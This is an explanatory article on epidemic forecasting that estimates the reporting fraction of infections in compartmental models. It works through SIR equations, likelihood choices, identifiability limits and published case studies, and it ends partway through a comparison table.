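# Correcting epidemic forecasts for under-reporting by fitting a reporting fraction

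## What is a reporting fraction, and why would a forecaster fit one?

The reporting fraction of an epidemic, usually written p, is the share of infections that appear in the official case count. If one in ten infections is counted, p is 0.1. Some papers call the fraction the detection, ascertainment or case-detection rate.

p is often far below 1. Lewnard, Paredes and colleagues tested 1,190 leftover swabs from routine screening in a Los Angeles health system and estimated that only one mpox infection in 33 was diagnosed (*Extensive cryptic circulation sustains mpox among men who have sex with men*, 2026). Only six people tested positive, so the uncertainty is wide (one in 16 to one in 68). In August 2026, Africa's public health agency estimated that 30 to 40 percent of Ebola cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were being detected, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak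 may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026).

Epidemic forecasts mostly start from case counts. A forecaster takes a mathematical model of transmission, adjusts its parameters until its output matches the counts so far, and runs it forward. If the counts miss most infections, the model can misjudge how many people have already had the disease, and so how many can still catch it. One remedy is to add the reporting fraction p, the share of infections that are reported as cases, to the model and estimate it along with the other parameters.

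### From infection to official case

Before an infection is counted as an official case, the person usually has to feel ill, seek care and get a test. The test has to come back positive, and somebody has to send the result to the health authority. Suppose half of infected people fall ill and see a doctor, 40 percent of those get a test, and 90 percent of the tests lead to a notified case. Then the reporting fraction is p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, and each reported case stands for about five and a half infections. The multiplication is correct only if each share is calculated among the people who got through the previous step.

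Epidemiologists draw this chain as a pyramid, with all infections at the base and the national count at the tip. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) divides the losses by where they occur. It defines under-ascertainment as the loss of people who never seek care, perhaps because they have no symptoms, cannot pay or live too far from a clinic. Underreporting is the loss of people who seek care but whose doctor orders no test, or whose diagnosis never reaches the authorities. In the paper's worked example, 90 percent of infections cause symptoms, 60 percent of people with symptoms seek care, and 55 percent of those who seek care are counted, so p is about 0.30. Forecasters tend to call both losses under-reporting, and p accounts for both.

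Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, worked through the chain for that city's first COVID-19 wave, from March to May 2020. These are their average estimates for each step, with the running product alongside:

| Step | Share who pass it | Share of all infections left |
|---|---|---|
| Has symptoms | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Meets the official criteria for a test | 0.43 | 0.36 |
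| Seeks care | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gets a test | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Tests positive | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Enters the city's count | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Together, the steps lose about 94 percent of infections, though no single step loses nearly that many. Allowing for uncertainty at every step, Desta and colleagues estimated 18 infections per reported case, with a plausible range of 12 to 29. Most of that uncertainty comes from the row for the share of people seeking care who got a test. Their own survey suggested that only about a fifth did. They thought this too low for a pandemic and took 75 percent, a figure from the 2009 influenza pandemic, as the most likely value. Had the survey been right, p would have been below 2 percent. The value in the first row is probably too high too, since it comes from reported cases, and people with symptoms are the ones who get reported.

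Sometimes one step accounts for most of the under-reporting. For infectious diarrhoea in Beijing, *Epidemiological pattern and incidence estimation of infectious diarrhea before the COVID-19 pandemic* assumes that 37 to 77 percent of patients see a doctor and that the laboratory test misses at most 5 percent of infections. But clinics take samples from fewer than 4 percent of cases, which is the main reason p is only about 1 to 3 percent.

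Many forecasting models use a single constant p, which is also a simplification. Eales, McCaw and Shearer (2024), in *Biases in Routine Influenza Surveillance Indicators Used to Monitor Infection Incidence*, write the number of laboratory-confirmed influenza cases as the product of four quantities: the number of infections, the chance that an infected person visits a clinic and enters its records, the chance that they are tested, and the test's sensitivity. The chances of being recorded at a clinic and of being tested vary with age and over time. In Toronto, the estimated number of infections per case fell from 28 to 14 in about two months as more people became eligible for testing.

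### Missing cases and late cases

Recent case counts are also low because some reports have not arrived yet. *Nowcast-It* puts typical delays at several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. These delays create a false dip at the end of the curve, which fills in as the late reports arrive.

Correcting for delay is similar to correcting for under-reporting. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, give the example of a day with four cases on record so far. If past experience suggests that 40 percent of a day's cases have come in by this point, the final total should be about 4 / 0.40 = 10. The arithmetic is the same as dividing by p, but the 40 percent comes from earlier days whose totals are now complete, and in a few weeks anyone can check whether the answer was 10. Infections that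 are never reported can't be checked this way, because no later revision of the case count will show how many there were.

Delay can still damage a forecast. In *Reporting delays*, a study from Delft University of Technology, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024) looked at the first COVID-19 wave in eight regions. In Spain, daily deaths peaked on 1 April 2020, but the recorded number of infectious people peaked 22 days later. In a standard epidemic model the two should peak together, because daily deaths are a fixed proportion of the people currently infectious, so the group took the gap as evidence of delay. They searched for the pattern of delays whose removal would realign infections, recoveries and deaths, removed it, fitted a model to the cleaned data and made forecasts. They then added the delays back to the forecasts before scoring them against the reported figures.

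Removing reporting delays cut forecast error by up to 50 percent. Forecasts improved by nearly that much in Denmark, by a small margin in Germany, and little in Wuhan and Hubei. The method assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same, and the group suspects that the rapid growth of testing in China broke that assumption. The Delft model still left out infections that were never reported, because it treated the reported cases, once moved to their proper dates, as all the infections.

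### The model underneath

Most of the models at issue are compartmental: they divide a population into groups and use equations for the flows between them. The simplest is the SIR model, which goes back to work by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in 1927. It splits a population of N people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed (R), where removed means recovered and immune, or dead:

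dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. In reality only a share S/N of contacts are susceptible, hence the term βSI/N, which is the incidence: new infections per day. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious, so that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Dividing one rate by the other gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. (The letter R does double duty in this field. In the third equation it counts removed people; elsewhere it is the reproduction number under current conditions, which in this model equals R0 × S/N.)

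With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day, R0 is 2. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infectious people then grows exponentially at 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days. Each infection also reduces the number of susceptible people. Once S/N has fallen to 1/R0, or one half, each infectious person infects one other on average, and the number of infectious people peaks. New infections continue after the peak. The share z of the population infected by the end, known as the final size, satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z), which gives about 80 percent for R0 = 2. The rest escape infection because no infectious people remain to infect them.

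If everyone was susceptible at the start, cumulative infections in this model are N − S, and cumulative reported cases are p times that. The difference hardly shows during exponential growth, because a constant fraction of an exponential curve grows at the same rate. It starts to matter when susceptible people become scarce. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows that someone who trusts the counts would estimate the susceptible population as (1 − p)N + pS. With p = 0.1 and half the population already infected, that estimate is 95 percent of N, so an epidemic at its peak would appear to have barely begun.

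### What the forecast is a forecast of

The harm from a wrong p depends on which quantity the forecaster wants to estimate. Suppose a city of one million people has 50,000 reported cases to date, and two forecasters agree that β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2 but disagree about p.

| | If p = 1 | If p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infections so far | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Current reproduction number | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Peak in the number infectious | about 17 days away | today |
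| Infections by the end | 797,000 | 797,000 |
| Reported cases by the end | 797,000 | 79,700 |

The peak date differs by more than two weeks between the two columns and the final case count by a factor of ten, but the final number of infections is the same because it depends only on R0. A forecast of next week's reported cases made much earlier, in the growth phase, would also have been nearly the same for both. The example is easier than real forecasting in one respect, because β is fixed. The daily counts would therefore distinguish the two cases, since the model gives about 9,300 new reported cases a day in the first column and 3,100 in the second. A forecaster who also has to estimate β can explain a slow curve in more than one way.

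Hospital demand is a separate forecasting target, and often the one that matters most to planners. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combines dozens of models into a weekly forecast of influenza admissions for the current week and the next two; CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 for the week ending 28 November. An error in p can cancel out in a forecast of admissions. If one reported case in twenty has been ending up in hospital, a forecaster can apply that ratio to future reported cases without knowing how many infections lie behind them, as long as reporting stays the same. But if the forecaster instead multiplies estimated infections by a risk of hospitalisation per infection taken from elsewhere, such as another country, an estimate of infections that is five times too high will make the forecast of beds needed five times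 too high.

Peaks also matter to hospitals. *Predicting seasonal influenza outbreaks with regime shift-informed dynamics* gives staffing and resource allocation as reasons to predict the timing and height of an influenza peak. Peaks are hard to forecast even when under-reporting is not the main problem. During a diphtheria outbreak among displaced people from Myanmar in Bangladesh, modellers used one model to forecast cases, the peak date and the need for beds. *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals* reports that the first forecast, dated 12 December 2017, put the peak in the Balukhali camp on 19 December, with 303 cases. Balukhali reported 54 cases that day. The outbreak had already peaked on 10 December, though nobody could have concluded that from the data available when the forecast was made.

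### Assume it, set it or fit it

The simplest approach is to assume p = 1 and treat reported cases as all infections. This complete-reporting model has one fewer parameter to estimate, and it may do no harm when forecasting next week's case count. But it can bias estimates, even for a disease at a steady level. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, studied a model in which expected cases in each period are a constant plus φ times the previous period's cases. Under the model's assumptions, φ is a reproduction number. When each case has only some chance of being counted, the correlation between one period's count and the next weakens, and a forecaster who ignores this will estimate φ too low. By their formulas, a true φ of 0.8 would be estimated as about 0.52 when 40 percent of cases are reported. Dividing the counts by 0.4 does not correct the estimate, because multiplying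 a whole series by a constant does not change the correlation between neighbouring values. This bias should matter less in a fast-growing epidemic, where the trend carries more of the information.

A corrected model uses a p below 1. The forecaster can set p from outside evidence, for example with a step-by-step estimate like Toronto's, and then fit β to the case counts with p held fixed. How well this works depends on the quality of the evidence, and Toronto's was consistent with anything from 12 to 29 infections per case.

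The forecaster can instead fit p and β together. Many models include p. For example, *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (2025) builds a reporting proportion into standard compartmental models, one of which tracks reported and unreported infections as separate groups. Fitting is most tempting early in a new outbreak, when case counts arrive every day but no survey has yet measured how many infections they miss. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* examines whether those counts contain enough information to determine p. If they do not, the fit will still produce a value for p, and the forecast will depend on it.

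## How is a reporting fraction added to a model and fitted?

Modellers usually add p to an epidemic model in one of three ways. They can leave the equations unchanged and scale down the output, split infectious people into reported and unreported groups, or rewrite the equations in terms of reported cases. When p is constant and everyone is equally infectious, all three describe the same epidemic, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience.

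### Scaling the output

People transmit an infection whether or not anyone counts it. The simplest approach therefore keeps the SIR equations as they are and adds one line to convert infections into reports:

expected reports in a week = p × new infections in that week

CANMOD's *Fitting to Real Data*, a tutorial from a Canadian network of disease modellers, uses this line to add under-reporting to a ready-made SIR model. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) does the same in a model where infection and recovery happen at random. The conversion can also include reporting delays. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026), a study of COVID-19, uses a constant reporting rate and spreads each day's infections over later days according to a distribution of delays.

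Output scaling works with any transmission model. It does assume that being reported makes no difference to how much a person transmits.

### Separate groups for reported and unreported infections

That assumption fails if people stay at home after a positive test, or if the people who get tested are the sickest and most infectious. In *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, Bergström, Favero and Britton divide infectious people into a reported group, I_r, and an unreported group, I_u, with their own transmission rates:

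dS/dt = −(β_r I_r + β_u I_u)S/N

dI_r/dt = p(β_r I_r + β_u I_u)S/N − γI_r

dI_u/dt = (1 − p)(β_r I_r + β_u I_u)S/N − γI_u

A share p of new infections enters the reported group, and both groups recover at the same rate, so reported people remain a share p of everyone infectious. Adding the last two equations then gives back the ordinary SIR model, with a transmission rate that is a weighted average:

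β* = pβ_r + (1 − p)β_u

Case counts can therefore reveal β* at best. They contain no information about who infected whom, and so cannot separate β_r from β_u.

The split can be used to explore what would happen if reporting changed. Suppose reported people isolate, so that β_r is 0.2 per day and β_u is 0.5. If a third of infections are reported, β* is 0.4. Doubling p to two thirds lowers β* to 0.3, and with γ = 0.2 the basic reproduction number falls from 2 to 1.5. In a model that only scales the output, doubling p would double the reported cases without changing the number of infections.

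Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, used a split of this kind to model the start of the COVID-19 epidemic in China. In the preprint, they reran the fitted model assuming that undocumented infections were not contagious, and the model produced 66 percent fewer reported infections across China between 10 and 23 January 2020. Liu, Magal and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Unreported Cases in the COVID-19 Epidemic Outbreak in Wuhan, China*, also modelled reported and unreported cases. They set the model's parameters from case reports up to 31 January and projected the epidemic under interventions of varying strength.

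### The reported epidemic as a smaller epidemic

Multiplying the SIR equations by p shows what a constant reporting fraction does to the case curve. Write S_p = pS, I_p = pI and R_p = pR. Since p × βSI/N is the same as β(pS)(pI)/(pN), the equations become:

dS_p/dt = −βS_p I_p/(pN)

dI_p/dt = βS_p I_p/(pN) − γI_p

dR_p/dt = γI_p

These are the SIR equations for a population of pN instead of N. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, S_p begins close to pN, and the reported cases match those of an epidemic in a smaller, fully susceptible population. For example, a city of one million that reports a tenth of its infections has the same case curve as a town of 100,000 that reports all of them, if β and γ are equal and the town starts with a tenth as many infectious people.

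So a forecaster who fits p with N known is fitting an effective population size, pN. In the growth phase S_p/(pN) is close to 1 and p drops out of the equations, so the information about p comes from how many reports have accumulated by the time growth slows. With R0 = 2, the number of infectious people peaks once half the population has caught the disease, which is when cumulative reports reach pN/2. In a city of one million, a peak at 50,000 cumulative reports means p = 0.1 and a peak at 5,000 means p = 0.01, as long as susceptible depletion alone caused the peak. Because nobody catches the disease twice in an SIR model, p cannot be smaller than cumulative reports divided by N.

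Deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic show why it matters that S(0) is close to N. Like reported cases, deaths are a roughly constant fraction of infections. In *Fitting Epidemic Models to Data*, Earn, Park and Bolker (2024) fitted an SIR model to daily deaths from pneumonia and influenza in Philadelphia, a city of 1.77 million. They assumed that 2.5 percent of cases were fatal, which gave an effective population of 44,221, the number who would have died if everyone had caught the disease. They estimated an initial susceptible population of 15,300 on that scale and an R0 of 6.4.

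But the death curve determines only the 15,300 and the reproduction number at the start of the wave, which was 2.2. If the fatal share had been just under 0.9 percent, the same curve would have implied an effective population of 15,300, all of them susceptible, and an R0 of 2.2. Case counts are ambiguous in the same way, because they determine p multiplied by the initial number of susceptible people. Bergström, Favero and Britton prove that case counts cannot distinguish a low p from widespread prior immunity.

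In *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, Trejo and Hengartner (2022) rewrite the model in a slightly different way. They keep track of U, the number of people with no reported infection so far, and I_p, the number of reported people who are still infectious. In these terms:

new reports per day = (β/p) × (U/N − (1 − p)) × I_p

This is the usual SIR expression when p = 1. If p is below 1, new reports stop when U falls to (1 − p)N, because by then everyone has been infected and the people left in U had infections that went unreported.

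This form is useful because U and I_p can both be calculated from the case record. U is the population minus all reports to date. For I_p, Trejo and Hengartner add up past reports, weighting each by the probability that the person has not yet recovered. They can then calculate the expected reports for any day from the actual reports up to the day before, so the model restarts from the data every day and errors do not build up. This allows a single β to be used across several waves. However, β is then an average over periods of higher and lower transmission, and the fitted curve is too high in the troughs and too low near the peaks.

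### Choosing what to estimate

Fitting is much the same whichever form the forecaster picks. The forecaster takes the population N from a census and usually fits β, p, the initial number of infectious people and a parameter for the noise in the counts. The recovery rate γ is better taken from clinical data, because fitting it as well can make the estimate of p unreliable.

CANMOD's tutorial has a good example, using weekly reports of scarlet fever in Ontario in 1929 and 1930:

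| | γ free | γ fixed at 1 per week |
|---|---|---|
| β per week | 34.8 | 1.12 |
| γ per week | 34.7 | 1 |
| p | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Misfit (lower is better) | 428.2 | 430.0 |
| Did the search converge? | No | Yes |

The curves look alike, but p differs by a factor of thirty. In both columns β − γ is about 0.12 per week, as the early growth requires. A γ of 34.7 implies that people are infectious for about five hours, and R0 is then only 1.003. An SIR epidemic with an R0 that low ends after infecting less than 1 percent of the population, so p has to be large to account for the number of reports. If people are infectious for a week, R0 is 1.12, about a fifth of the population catches the disease, and a p of 0.011 is enough. An error in the assumed infectious period therefore causes an error in p. CANMOD recommends giving γ a prior, a range of plausible values, because fixing it at one number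 hides this uncertainty.

The search also needs starting values. The slope of early counts plotted on a logarithmic scale gives the growth rate, and adding γ gives a first guess at β. There is often little information for guessing p, and Trejo and Hengartner started at 0.5. Most software searches more reliably when parameters can take any value, so modellers often work with log β, which keeps β positive, and log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps p between 0 and 1.

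### Comparing the model with the counts

For each trial set of parameters, the computer solves the equations numerically and calculates the expected count for every reporting period. If S falls from 800,000 to 780,000 in a week, there were 20,000 new infections, and with p = 0.1 the expected count is 2,000. Earn and colleagues point out that modellers sometimes mistakenly compare a weekly count with the model's instantaneous rate on one day, instead of adding up the model's infections over the whole week.

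The comparison uses a likelihood, which is the probability of getting the actual counts if the trial parameters were correct. Calculating it requires assuming how counts scatter around their expected value, μ. If each infection has an independent chance p of being reported, the count follows a binomial distribution. When p is small, this is close to a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Real counts usually scatter more widely, because laboratories close, reports arrive in batches and outbreaks cluster. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with an extra parameter, r, which the forecaster estimates along with the others. A smaller r means more scatter.

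| Distribution of the count | Variance | Standard deviation if μ = 100 | Standard deviation if μ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, p = 0.1 | (1 − p)μ | 9.5 | 95 |
| Poisson | μ | 10 | 100 |
| Negative binomial, r = 25 | μ + μ²/r | 22 | about 2,000 |

The choice of distribution makes a moderate difference for a small outbreak and a decisive one for national counts. If a Poisson model expects 10,000 cases, a count of 10,500 is five standard deviations too high, and the fit will change β and p to match what may be a batch of late forms. If the errors in different periods are independent, the likelihood of the whole series is the product of the probabilities for each period. In practice the computer adds their logarithms.

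### Searching and sampling

One way to fit the model is to search for the parameters with the highest likelihood. An optimiser changes the values a little at a time and keeps the changes that raise the likelihood, so it can get stuck at values that are better than those nearby but not the best overall. The study of COVID-19 and mobility reduces this risk by running the search from many random starting points. To see how precisely the data determine p, a forecaster can fix it at 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and so on, refit the other parameters for each value, and plot the best likelihood against p. A flat plot means that many values of p fit about equally well.

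The Bayesian alternative is to sample parameter values from their posterior distribution. Trejo and Hengartner used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which starts from one set of values for β, p and r and proposes a small random change. The algorithm accepts the new set if it is more probable than the current one, given the data and the prior, and otherwise accepts it with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities. After many steps, it has visited each region of parameter space in proportion to its probability. Trejo and Hengartner discarded the first 40,000 steps and kept the next 40,000.

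The forecaster can run the model forward with every sampled combination of β and p. The spread of the resulting curves then includes the uncertainty about p, which a forecast from the single best fit leaves out.

### What goes wrong with cumulative counts

Many modellers have instead fitted a curve to the running total of cases by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between model and data. Running totals are smooth and the fits look excellent.

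Least squares treats the error at each point as independent, but errors in a running total carry forward. If a health authority misses 50 cases in week five, the weekly series has one bad point, while the running total is 50 too low in week five and every week after it. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested the effect on simulated outbreaks, 500 at each of three noise levels. They fitted the same model to the weekly counts and to the running totals. Both gave about the right R0 on average, but with running totals, the 99 percent confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25 percent of the time.

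King and colleagues used a negative binomial error in these fits, so a better error distribution does not fix the problem. The problem probably affects the estimate of p even more than that of R0, although they did not test this. Their R0 estimates were right on average because R0 depends on the growth rate, which running totals preserve. But p is estimated from a slight bend away from exponential growth, and a few weeks of correlated errors can look like a bend.

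Least squares also weights the data unevenly. *A Retrospective Study of the Effects of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions on Influenza* notes that a fit to running totals alone favours the later points, where the numbers are largest. A fit to weekly counts favours the peak instead. *Informing policy via dynamic models*, on cholera in Haiti, explains that an error counts far more when incidence is high than when it is low.

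### Eight countries with and without under-reporting

Trejo and Hengartner applied their model to daily COVID-19 counts from eight countries in the Americas, up to 18 May 2021. They held the distribution of recovery times fixed, with a mean of about 10.3 days, and estimated β and p from the day each country introduced its first restrictions. They then repeated the fit with p = 1.

| Country | Fitted p (95% interval) | β per day, p fitted | β per day, p = 1 |
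|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 (0.36–0.50) | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Brazil | 0.31 (0.26–0.37) | 0.117 | 0.110 |
| Mexico | 0.07 (0.06–0.08) | 0.117 | 0.105 |
| Argentina | 0.39 (0.32–0.51) | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| Chile | 0.34 (0.28–0.43) | 0.112 | 0.107 |
| Colombia | 0.34 (0.28–0.44) | 0.114 | 0.109 |
| Peru | 0.19 (0.16–0.23) | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Panama | 0.44 (0.38–0.54) | 0.110 | 0.105 |

The complete-reporting model gives a lower β everywhere. It overestimates how many people remain susceptible, so it can reproduce a slowdown in cases only with weaker transmission. If p is 0.1 and half the population has been infected, a model with p = 1 matches that day's reports when β is 53 percent of its true value.

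In the table, fitting p raises β by only 5 to 12 percent, but the increase matters because these epidemics were close to the threshold for growth. For the United States, multiplying β by the mean recovery time gives a reproduction number of about 1.16 with p fitted and 1.10 with p = 1, so fitting p makes the margin above 1 more than 50 percent larger.

The estimates of p are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. The model uses one constant β for more than a year of lockdowns and reopenings. If restrictions or caution slowed an epidemic, the model can reproduce the slowdown only through susceptible depletion, which lowers the estimate of p. Trejo and Hengartner also averaged the counts over seven days before fitting, so neighbouring days share errors. This is a milder form of the problem with running totals, and it tends to make intervals too narrow.

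The estimate for Mexico implies about 15 infections for every reported case. Trejo and Hengartner believe it because the model fits well and the interval is narrow, but the Ontario example shows that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular p. Better support comes from outside the model. Mexico did very few tests per reported case, and a separate analysis of excess deaths found that it had under-reported COVID-19 deaths by a factor of three. The factors of 15 and three are compatible if severely ill patients were much more likely to get a test.

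### Influenza and COVID-19 in one Montana county

Kalachev, Graham and Landguth (2024), in *A simple modification to the classical SIR model*, fitted the smaller-epidemic version directly. They multiplied S, I and R by the reporting fraction, as in the derivation above, and used least squares on cumulative weekly cases to estimate p, β, γ and the initial number infectious.

The first test of the method used simulated epidemics in a population of 100,000. When the true reporting fraction p was 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, the estimates were 0.0103, 0.5002 and 0.9901. This shows that the method works when the model is exactly right and the data are nearly perfect. The added noise was 1 percent of each weekly count, far less than in real surveillance.

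For the 2016–17 influenza season in Missoula County, Montana, Kalachev and colleagues estimated p at 0.012, with an R0 of 1.46 and an infectious period of seven and a half days. At that p, about 640 reported cases corresponded to about 53,600 infections. A very low p is plausible for influenza because most people with flu never get tested. The estimate depends on how many people were susceptible at the start. Kalachev and colleagues subtracted those protected by that season's vaccine and counted everyone else as susceptible, including people with immunity from earlier infections. If only half of the people counted as susceptible could catch the virus, the same curve would imply a p of about 0.024.

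For COVID-19 in the same county in autumn 2020, they estimated p at 0.992, or almost complete reporting. They attributed this to public awareness, thorough testing and contact tracing. The CDC's national estimate was far lower, with about 25 percent of infections reported up to September 2021.

The other fitted parameters, an R0 of 1.03 and an infectious period of about 15 hours, give reason for doubt. Kalachev and colleagues interpret the 15 hours as the time before people went into isolation, which would require nearly every infected person, including those without symptoms, to isolate within a day. A more likely explanation is the trade-off from the scarlet fever example. If people were infectious for a week on average, an SIR epidemic with the same early growth rate and the same number of reported cases would have an R0 of about 1.3 and a p of about 0.12.

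Kalachev and colleagues also compared the model with an ordinary SIR model using AICc, a score that falls with closer fit and rises with extra parameters. The ordinary model did slightly better, at 194.1 against 197.4. But γ was free in both models, and a very short infectious period had the same effect on the fit as a low p would have had. Adding p therefore could not improve the fit, so the comparison is poor evidence that reporting was complete.

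### Why not divide the counts by p?

If p is known and the fit uses least squares, dividing the counts by p and fitting an ordinary model to the result is simpler and works equally well. With Y reports and H infections, (Y/p − H)² equals (Y − pH)²/p², and dividing every term by the same p² does not change which β fits best.

If p is unknown and the reports are divided by it, a larger p shrinks all the squared errors, so a search over β and p together will favour values of p that are too high. Dividing also makes the data look more precise than they are. One hundred reports have a Poisson standard deviation of 10, or 10 percent. Dividing by p = 0.1 gives 1,000 infections, and treating these as a direct count makes the standard deviation appear to be about 3 percent.

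The damage is greatest in models that predict each period's cases from those of the period before, such as the one Slater and Bebeziqi studied. There, dividing by p leaves the reproduction number φ too low, and it also distorts the model's other parameter, the constant inflow of cases from outside. Suppose φ is 0.8 and five cases per period come from outside, which gives an average of 25 cases. With p = 0.4 the average count is 10, but chance will often make it 7 or 13, and dividing by 0.4 turns these into 17.5 and 32.5. Their formulas give the following:

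| | True cases | Reports divided by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 | 25 |
| Variance | 69 | 107 |
| Estimated φ | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Estimated cases from outside | 5 | 12 |

The correction restores the average but does not remove the extra variance. This variance keeps the correlation between periods low, so the fit misclassifies locally transmitted cases as imported.

Slater and Bebeziqi model the missed cases explicitly. True cases follow the transmission model, reports are a binomial sample of them, and the two layers are estimated together. For rotavirus in the German state of Saarland, they estimated the reporting fraction p at 27 percent, with an interval of 21 to 36 percent. When they fixed p at 1, φ fell substantially and the estimated share of cases from sources outside the state rose.

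This estimate of p relies on the assumption that true cases have only Poisson variation around their expected number. If they vary more than that, the extra scatter can't be distinguished from the scatter caused by under-reporting. Bracher and Held allowed for such variation in an earlier analysis of German rotavirus data, and had to fix p in advance.

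## Can case counts alone determine the reporting fraction?

Case counts contain no information about the reporting fraction, p, while an epidemic grows exponentially. They can determine p once the epidemic slows because fewer susceptible people remain, but only if the forecaster knows the population size and how many people were already immune, and can rule out other causes of the slowdown. In practice, the forecaster also needs to know how long people stay infectious.

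Modellers call this a problem of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would allow only one value for it. It is practically identifiable if the noisy and incomplete data available narrow it to a useful range. A lack of structural identifiability is more serious, because collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

### Exponential growth

Early in an outbreak, each infectious person infects β others per day, and a share p of those infections enters the counts. If I(0) people are infectious at the start, then:

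expected reports per day = p × β × I(0) × exp((β − γ)t)

A forecaster who knows γ can get β from the growth rate, and then p × I(0) from the height of the curve. But the counts do not determine p and I(0) separately. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, an outbreak initially produces four reports a day whether it starts with 10 infectious people and complete reporting (p = 1), 100 people and p = 0.1, or 1,000 people and p = 0.01.

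Demongeot and Magal (2023), in *Data-Driven Mathematical Modeling Approaches for COVID-19*, give an example from the start of the epidemic in mainland China, when cumulative reports were growing at about 0.265 per day. They assumed that half of infections were reported and that people were infectious for five days, and calculated that 1,521 people were infectious at the start of the period. Their formula divides by the reporting fraction, so a fraction of 5 percent would have given about 15,200. The transmission rate, β, is 0.465 per day in both cases.

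Early forecasts for Wuhan varied widely. Roda, Varughese and colleagues (2020), in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, concluded that non-identifiability was the main reason. As *From apparent to true* summarises their argument, different combinations of the transmission rate and the case-infection ratio can fit the same confirmed cases equally well and still lead to very different predictions. In *Nonidentifiability in Parameter Estimation of Simple and Complex Epidemic Models*, Roda's co-author Michael Li traces the problem to reporting. He points out that positive tests are an unknown and highly variable fraction of infections, so equally good fits can imply very different numbers of hidden infections.

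A more detailed model did not help. Roda and colleagues compared an SIR model with an SEIR model, which adds a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious. The SIR model scored much better on the Akaike information criterion, which is closely related to the AICc score that Kalachev and colleagues used.

### How depletion reveals p

After K cumulative reports, about K/p people have been infected. If everyone was susceptible at the start, the share of the population still susceptible is 1 − K/(pN). Putting this into the SIR equation for infectious people gives their growth rate:

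growth rate ≈ β(1 − K/(pN)) − γ

The reporting fraction p appears only in K/(pN), the share of the population infected so far. While that share is close to zero, p has almost no effect on the growth rate.

The table applies the formula to a city of one million with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. The last column shows how far daily reports have fallen below the original exponential curve if p is 0.1. Growth in daily reports slows a little more than growth in the number of infectious people, because each infectious person also infects fewer others as susceptible people become scarcer.

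| Cumulative reports | Growth rate if p = 1 | Growth rate if p = 0.1 | Shortfall in daily reports if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.196 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 0.198 | 0.180 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 27% |
| 50,000 | 0.180 | 0 | 91% |

At 1,000 cumulative reports, a city with p = 0.1 is reporting about 200 cases a day. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about 7 percent, so a shortfall of 3 percent is too small to detect. At 10,000 reports the shortfall is 27 percent. That would be obvious if the counts had only Poisson scatter, but surveillance data commonly have wider, negative binomial scatter, which could easily make daily counts vary by 20 percent. A slightly lower β can also account for part of the shortfall.

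In this example, depletion becomes fairly easy to see once about a tenth of the population has been infected, whatever the value of p. By then the city has 10,000 reports if p is 0.1 and 100,000 if p is 1. An outbreak that ends after infecting 1 percent of the city never reaches that point. Counts can rule out very low values of p sooner than high ones. For example, if the city has 10,000 reports and growth has not slowed at all, p is probably well above 0.1, as long as β has not risen in the meantime.

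### Prior immunity

Now suppose that a share π of the population was immune before the outbreak. The share still susceptible after K reports is then 1 − π − K/(pN), and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate ≈ [β(1 − π) − γ] − (β/p) × (K/N)

This is a straight line when plotted against K/N. If the forecaster knows γ, the line's intercept gives β(1 − π) and its slope gives β/p. These are two measurements for three unknowns: β, π and p.

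*Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* proves that the case curve cannot determine β, p and π separately, even when γ is known. Bergström, Favero and Britton compare two sets of values for β, p and π that start with the same number of reported infectious people. The two sets produce identical curves if and only if they have the same β/p and the same β(1 − π). The proof rewrites the model as a single equation for the number of reported infectious people, in which the three parameters appear only through these two combinations.

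The paper's main example has γ = 1, so that one unit of time is the average infectious period. Here it is next to a second set of values that gives the same case curve without any prior immunity:

| | With prior immunity | Without prior immunity |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.40 | 0.28 |
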